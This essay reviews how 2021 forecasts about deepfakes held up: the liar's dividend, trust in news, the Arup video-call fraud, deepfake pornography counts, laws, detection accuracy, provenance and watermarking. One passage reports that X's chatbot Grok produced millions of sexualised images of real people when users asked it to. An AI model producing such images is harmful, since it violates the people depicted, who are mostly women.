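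The false denials worked against written reports. They raised support for the politician, even among supporters of the other party, and were more effective than an apology or silence. They had little effect against video, and they did not lower participants' general trust in the media. The liar's dividend is therefore real, but in these experiments politicians benefited from it mostly when denying written reports, where it does not depend on deepfakes. Schick's forecast, by contrast, was about video. The main caveat is that the researchers collected their data before realistic video generators became widely available, so a repeat today might give a different result.

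Real denials have had mixed results:

- In 2019 a Malaysian minister dismissed a leaked video that appeared to show him having sex with another man, which is a crime there. Schick says that he escaped punishment while the other man, who had confessed, went to prison. Nobody has publicly settled who was telling the truth.
- In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, called two embarrassing audio clips fabrications. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World could not settle the first, but judged the second authentic.
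- In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport. Journalists and thousands of other people had been there, and footage from many angles refuted him.
- In September 2025 Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI, after his own press office had treated it as real.

Wiblin suggested that the Malaysian case had a good side, since deniability could protect people from unjust laws. Schick replied that deniability protects people with power, and that the next video might show a minister taking a bribe or ordering a massacre. The contrast between the Malaysian minister and his alleged partner supports her view. But the Detroit case suggests a limit to this protection, since denial is much easier when there is only one recording and no independent witness.

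Doubt can also spread without a politician encouraging it. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to about 2,000 people in Britain. Few believed it, but over a third of those who saw a version without an explanation were unsure, and this uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters About Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warnings didn't help people spot fakes and made them more likely to call real videos fake. Alarming books about deepfakes may have the same effect. CSIS reports that Russia's heavy use of AI deceptions in the war in Ukraine made Ukrainians significantly more sceptical of everything they saw online.

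These findings fit Schick's fear better than the voting evidence fits the fear of swung elections. They are also compatible with the liar's dividend experiments, because a person can be more doubtful of videos in general and still believe a video of a particular politician in a particular scandal. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that by September 2026 experts were again worrying that voters would doubt what was real as well as fall for fakes.

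### Trust in news since 2020

If deepfakes had caused a general collapse of trust, surveys should show it. Gallup, an American polling company, asks how much confidence people have in the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The Reuters Institute at Oxford asks people in more than 40 countries whether they can trust most news most of the time.

| Year | Gallup, US: a great deal or fair amount of trust | Reuters Institute, US | Reuters Institute, all countries |
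|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| 2021 | 36% | 29% | 44% |
| 2022 | 34% | 26% | 42% |
| 2023 | 32% | 32% | 40% |
| 2024 | 31% | 32% | 40% |
| 2025 | 28% | 30% | 40% |

Gallup's series seems to confirm the forecast, but the Reuters Institute's does not. Its international figure jumped during the pandemic, fell back, and then stayed at 40% for three years while AI tools improved greatly. The American figures from the two surveys move in different directions, so the results depend a good deal on the question asked.

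The decline in media trust that Gallup measured began long before deepfakes. Trust stood at 72% in 1976 and had fallen to 32% by 2016, the year before the first deepfakes appeared. Trust also differs greatly by party. In 2025, about half of Democrats trusted the media, but only 8% of Republicans did. Years of attacks on the press by Republican politicians could explain this gap more easily than deepfakes, which people in both parties live with. The pandemic, the dispute over the 2020 election result and the decline of local newspapers all fall in the same period, and survey trends cannot separate their effects from those of AI.

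Another problem is that both surveys ask about news organisations, and somebody can distrust newspapers but still believe every video on their phone. A proper test of Schick's claim would be to show genuine recordings to comparable groups every year and count how many people believed them. Wiblin raised a version of this difficulty with her in 2021, pointing out that there was no good measure of how misinformed people had been in the past. She agreed that it was hard to answer.

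### Falling back on trusted sources

Wiblin's broader objection was that people who stopped trusting what they saw could go back to relying on reputable sources, as they did before recordings existed. Schick compared this to the age before the Enlightenment, when people believed what they were told because they had so little information. She thought too much information could have the same effect, through what she called "censorship through noise". She expected people who could not separate good information from bad to follow their instincts and believe what suited them.

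A field experiment in Germany tested almost exactly this. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to make some of its readers aware of how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. Those readers then trusted news less, including the newspaper's own, as Schick would predict. But they visited its website 2.5% more often over the following days, and after five months they were slightly more likely to have kept their subscriptions. A news source that can check images becomes more valuable to readers when they can't check the images themselves.

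The election cases support the same conclusion. Zelensky and Connolly could both end a rumour quickly because the public knew where to find them and reporters repeated their denials. I think the evidence so far favours Wiblin's objection for single fakes that a known person or newsroom can check.

It is weaker where people choose their trusted sources by political loyalty. Courts, election officials and many Republican administrators rejected the false claim that the 2020 election was stolen, but millions of voters trusted Trump instead. The German readers had also chosen a serious newspaper already, so they may be unusually inclined to turn to one. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, about two-thirds of Finns said they trusted most news, compared with less than a quarter of Hungarians and Greeks. The same convincing fake would probably do more harm in Hungary than in Finland.

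## Fraud, sexual imagery and the detection of fakes

Schick's predictions about harm to individuals were always more likely to come true than the fear that deepfakes would swing elections. An election fake has to persuade many people while reporters and opponents rebut it, whereas a fraudster has to persuade only one person, long enough to get a payment. A sexual deepfake can hurt its target even if every viewer knows it is fake.

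### The theft from Arup

Schick based her fraud forecast on a theft of about €250,000 in 2019. In January 2024, criminals took nearly a hundred times as much from Arup, a London engineering firm.

The fraud began with a phishing message to a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office. According to SCMP's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, the message appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first. He then joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, but everyone else on the call was fake. A senior police officer cited in HKFP (2024) said the criminals had built the imitations from video and audio they found on YouTube.

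The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, explains that the fraudsters had recorded the call beforehand, so the employee never had a conversation with anyone. The call was therefore less advanced than it sounds. The fraudsters played their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further orders by instant messaging. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. A notice from the Macao government says the fraud came to light only when staff contacted headquarters.

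The criminals used the deepfake only to overcome the employee's doubts. The rest of the scheme was business email compromise, an older fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive and orders a payment. Asking the finance chief a question during the meeting would probably have exposed the recording, and calling London on a known number almost certainly would have. Hong Kong's police recommend both kinds of check. They also suggest asking a caller to turn their head, though that may not work for long against software that swaps faces live.

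Thefts like this are rare in police records, though a few cases can involve large losses. The legislator had cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong within a year, but such a rise means little when the starting number is so small. The police, who started a separate count in 2023, had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. One was the Arup case, one was a gang that used face swaps to apply for HK$200,000 in loans, and in the third another fake finance chief obtained nearly HK$4 million. The Hong Kong government later also reported three cases, for January to November 2024, but one of them was a dating and cryptocurrency scam involving more than HK$360 million.

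### What the official losses include

The best national figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts losses from all complaints at $20.9 billion and notes that the FBI had never counted AI-related complaints separately before, so there is no trend to report yet.

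| Type of crime, 2025 | Losses with a reported AI link | All reported losses | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support scams | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

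The FBI's total for AI-linked losses includes fraud in which a chatbot was used to write messages or invent a profile, so it does not measure deepfake losses alone. Its breakdown by crime covers only about $799 million of the total. The closest figure to a measure of voice cloning against ordinary people is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these. The true figures are probably higher, because victims who don't realise that a voice was synthetic won't mention AI, a point the FBI makes about investment fraud. Arup alone lost nearly as much as all the American businesses that reported AI-linked email compromise in 2025, so either such large thefts are unusual or companies often don't recognise them.

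Official figures for 2026 are less useful, because they do not separate AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. British payment fraud losses in the first half of the year rose 8% from a year earlier, to £659.5 million (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026). Losses from payments that victims authorised themselves, the kind that impersonation produces, rose 22% to £316 million. In Singapore, scam losses fell from over S$500 million to S$410.6 million (Chua, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, 2026). Criminals in both countries could use the same AI tools, so something other than the tools must explain much of the difference.

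Schick's claim was mainly about what people would be able to fake, and she was right about that. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played listeners pairs of clips and found that they took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. Almost anyone can now copy a voice cheaply and well enough to fool a stranger, but the recorded losses suggest that most fraudsters still don't use cloned voices.

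### The forecast of 720,000 videos

Schick's most precise forecast was that steady doubling would bring the number of deepfake pornographic videos online to 720,000 by 2022. At first the numbers went her way. Sensity, an Amsterdam company that tracked deepfakes, counted 85,047 videos in December 2020, close to the 90,000 that her rate implied. With a doubling every six months, the number after *m* months would be:

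*N* = 85,047 × 2^(*m*/6)

| Date | Videos if the doubling had continued | Schick's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 85,047 (Sensity's count) | |
| June 2021 | 170,094 | 180,000 |
| December 2021 | 340,188 | |
| June 2022 | 680,376 | 720,000 |
| December 2022 | 1,360,752 | |
| June 2023 | 2,721,504 | |

No published count came near this. Home Security Heroes, a company that reviews security products, reported 95,820 deepfake videos in its *2023 State of Deepfakes*. If that number and Sensity's are comparable, the total grew by only 13% in more than two years.

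Sensity and Home Security Heroes probably did not measure the same thing. Sensity counted every deepfake video its own detection system found, at least nine-tenths of which were pornographic. Home Security Heroes describes 95,820 as the number of videos its researchers analysed, which may not be all that existed. Burgess's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reports at least 244,625 videos uploaded to 35 websites over seven years, more than twice Home Security Heroes' total for the whole internet. That figure counts uploads, so it may include duplicates and videos that were later deleted, and it excludes private groups and smaller sites.

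Burgess's figures are the most useful for testing the forecast because they show change over time on the same sites. People uploaded 73,000 videos in 2022 and 113,000 in the first nine months of 2023. Subtracting the 2023 uploads from the total leaves about 132,000 videos by the end of 2022, less than a fifth of what Schick had forecast for that summer. Uploads were roughly doubling every year, which is very fast growth, but they would have had to quadruple to meet her forecast. She was right that nearly all the victims would be women, whose share Home Security Heroes put at 99%.

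### "Nudify" tools and the law

A count of videos also leaves out most of the problem. Schick told Wiblin and Harris about a bot on the messaging service Telegram that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes. By 2020, users had shared more than 100,000 of these images in public channels, including some of children. That was more than the number of deepfake videos in Sensity's count. The bot's victims were mostly private individuals because it needed only a photograph, while making a video took some skill.

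"Nudify" apps and websites have since made this a business, and X, one of the largest social networks, briefly offered something similar. Around New Year 2026, its users asked Grok, the built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The estimate includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so not all of the images were nudes. It is still far beyond anything in Schick's forecast, which was too high for videos and did not cover images.

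Wiblin suggested to Schick that such fakes might do less harm once everyone knew how common they were. Schick thought this very optimistic, since the women targeted had consistently described being devastated, even by crude Photoshop fakes. Later cases support her. *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, published by the Manhattan District Attorney's Office on 14 September 2026, announced the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites. The sites had sold sexual videos of about 1,200 real people, overwhelmingly women, and openly advertised them as deepfakes, so no detector could have helped these women.

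Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg's seizure of 12 deepfake porn sites had a limited effect. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that it began with a complaint from one woman who had found images of herself. Bragg had charged nobody when he announced the seizure, and he said that many more sites were operating. *Deepfake-Pornos* (Wannenmacher, 2026) points out that prosecutors took the sites' addresses, which an operator can quickly replace, and that the offence is only a misdemeanour in New York. Taking down a celebrity site also does nothing for people whose abusive partners threaten to release deepfakes. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that Bragg knew of such threats.

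Pressure on the companies a site depends on can achieve more. MrDeepFakes, for years the best-known deepfake pornography site, closed in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. This probably explains Bragg's interest in what he called "the infrastructure of crime", particularly the firms that host the material.

When Schick wrote, the police could often do nothing for victims, and a studio could get a video removed faster with a copyright claim than the actress depicted in it could by complaining herself. The United States later made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent, through the Take It Down Act of May 2025, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

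The European Union has gone further and banned some of the tools. *Sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes the new AI Act rule, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers apps built to undress people in pictures, as well as general-purpose image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes and whose makers have not added reasonable safeguards. The rule applies only if the person is identifiable, the image looks realistic and the person has not explicitly agreed to it. It binds providers and businesses, but generally not people using AI privately. National criminal law governs private use, and a separate directive gives member states until 14 June 2027 to criminalise creating and publishing certain sexual fakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

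It is too early to know whether the ban works. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, found fake nudes of herself online in September and needed about ten days to get the pages taken down. On 1 December she complained that Austria had still not named an authority to enforce the ban. Schick had expected enforcement, especially across borders, to be harder than agreeing on a principle, and so far she looks right.

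### Better video and unreliable eyes

In 2021 Schick expected a YouTuber to match a Hollywood studio by the end of the decade. For short clips, this happened early. In June 2025 the betting company Kalshi aired an AI-made television advert during the NBA Finals. One filmmaker, PJ Accetturo, had made it in about two days for roughly $2,000, using Google's video generator Veo 3. He generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 usable ones, so the work still took patience and an experienced eye. Studios also make two-hour films, which are much harder because faces and rooms have to stay the same from scene to scene. Schick's book had earlier predicted that anyone with a smartphone would soon be able to do this almost free. The date was too early, but the prediction looks broadly correct now.

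The prediction that people would be unable to tell fakes from real media has also held up well. In *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (2024), Diel, Lalgi and colleagues pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, and the margin of error included 50%, the score expected from guessing. People scored 57% on video and 53% on images. Training, feedback or help from software raised the average to about 65%.

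People did slightly better in a larger single test. In *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft collected about 287,000 judgements from an online quiz, and 62% were right. But quiz players know that some of the pictures are fake and look for mistakes, whereas the Arup employee was doing his job. He also had information that no quiz provides, such as whether his finance chief would normally ask for a secret transfer, and he could have telephoned to check.

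### Detectors outside the laboratory

Schick predicted that no detector would work on every fake. As an example, she cited a competition run by Facebook and recalled that the winner claimed about 90%. The actual results were worse, which supports her argument. In Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best score was 82.56% on the public test videos and 65.18% on a hidden set that included videos from the internet.

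The gap arises because a detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, such as odd blending at the edge of a swapped face, and a new generator leaves different ones. Uploading a video also compresses it, which can erase the traces.

The gap remained five years later. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues gathered fakes that people had encountered in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on older benchmarks. A detector that lost half of a nearly perfect score would do about as well as guessing. Commercial detectors and open-source ones trained on the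 new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. In 2026, Visokay and colleagues found the same weakness in a detector of AI-written text when they tried it on unfamiliar texts.

Even a detector that kept its 90% in the real world would have trouble with rare fakes. Suppose that it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos. If *f* is the share of videos that are fake, the chance that a flagged video really is fake is:

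0.9*f* / (0.9*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*))

The share of the detector's alarms that are correct rises from 0.9% when one video in a thousand is fake to 69% when one in five is. A platform that scans every video therefore needs a far lower false alarm rate than an investigator who already has a reason to suspect one video. Schick's view that detection can only reduce the risk still seems about right.

### Provenance and watermarks

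Schick's preferred remedy was to prove that genuine media is genuine, using cryptographic provenance records. When someone takes a photograph, the camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the image data. It then uses a secret key to sign a record containing the hash and details such as the time and the device. Anyone can check the signature with the maker's public certificate, and recompute the hash to see whether the picture has changed. If an editor crops the picture in compatible software, the program adds a new signed entry to the picture's history. The main standard comes from C2PA, a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Truepic. Schick praised its work to Wiblin, though as an adviser to Truepic she has an interest in this remedy too.

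Some ordinary devices now have the technology built in, as she suggested. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach a signed record to every photograph from their camera app. But the record is usually stored as metadata, which a screenshot or an upload can remove. Almost all older photographs lack a record too, so a missing one doesn't prove that a photograph is fake. A valid record identifies only the device or program that signed the file, so someone can photograph a fake on a good screen and get a valid signature. In September 2025 Nikon had to revoke the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture that did not come from the camera.

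Watermarks mark AI-made files rather than genuine ones. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that only matching software can find. Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression. Watermarking doesn't help with generators that don't use it, and anyone who runs an open-source model can switch the watermark off. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) also describes a tool that removes watermarks without requiring details of how they work. After its use, even the most resistant scheme tested was detectable in only 43% of images.

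These tools are of little use if viewers never see the results. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. Several of these companies had publicly backed the C2PA standard. Schick warned in 2021 that wide adoption would be harder than building the tools, and this may be her most accurate prediction about verifying media.
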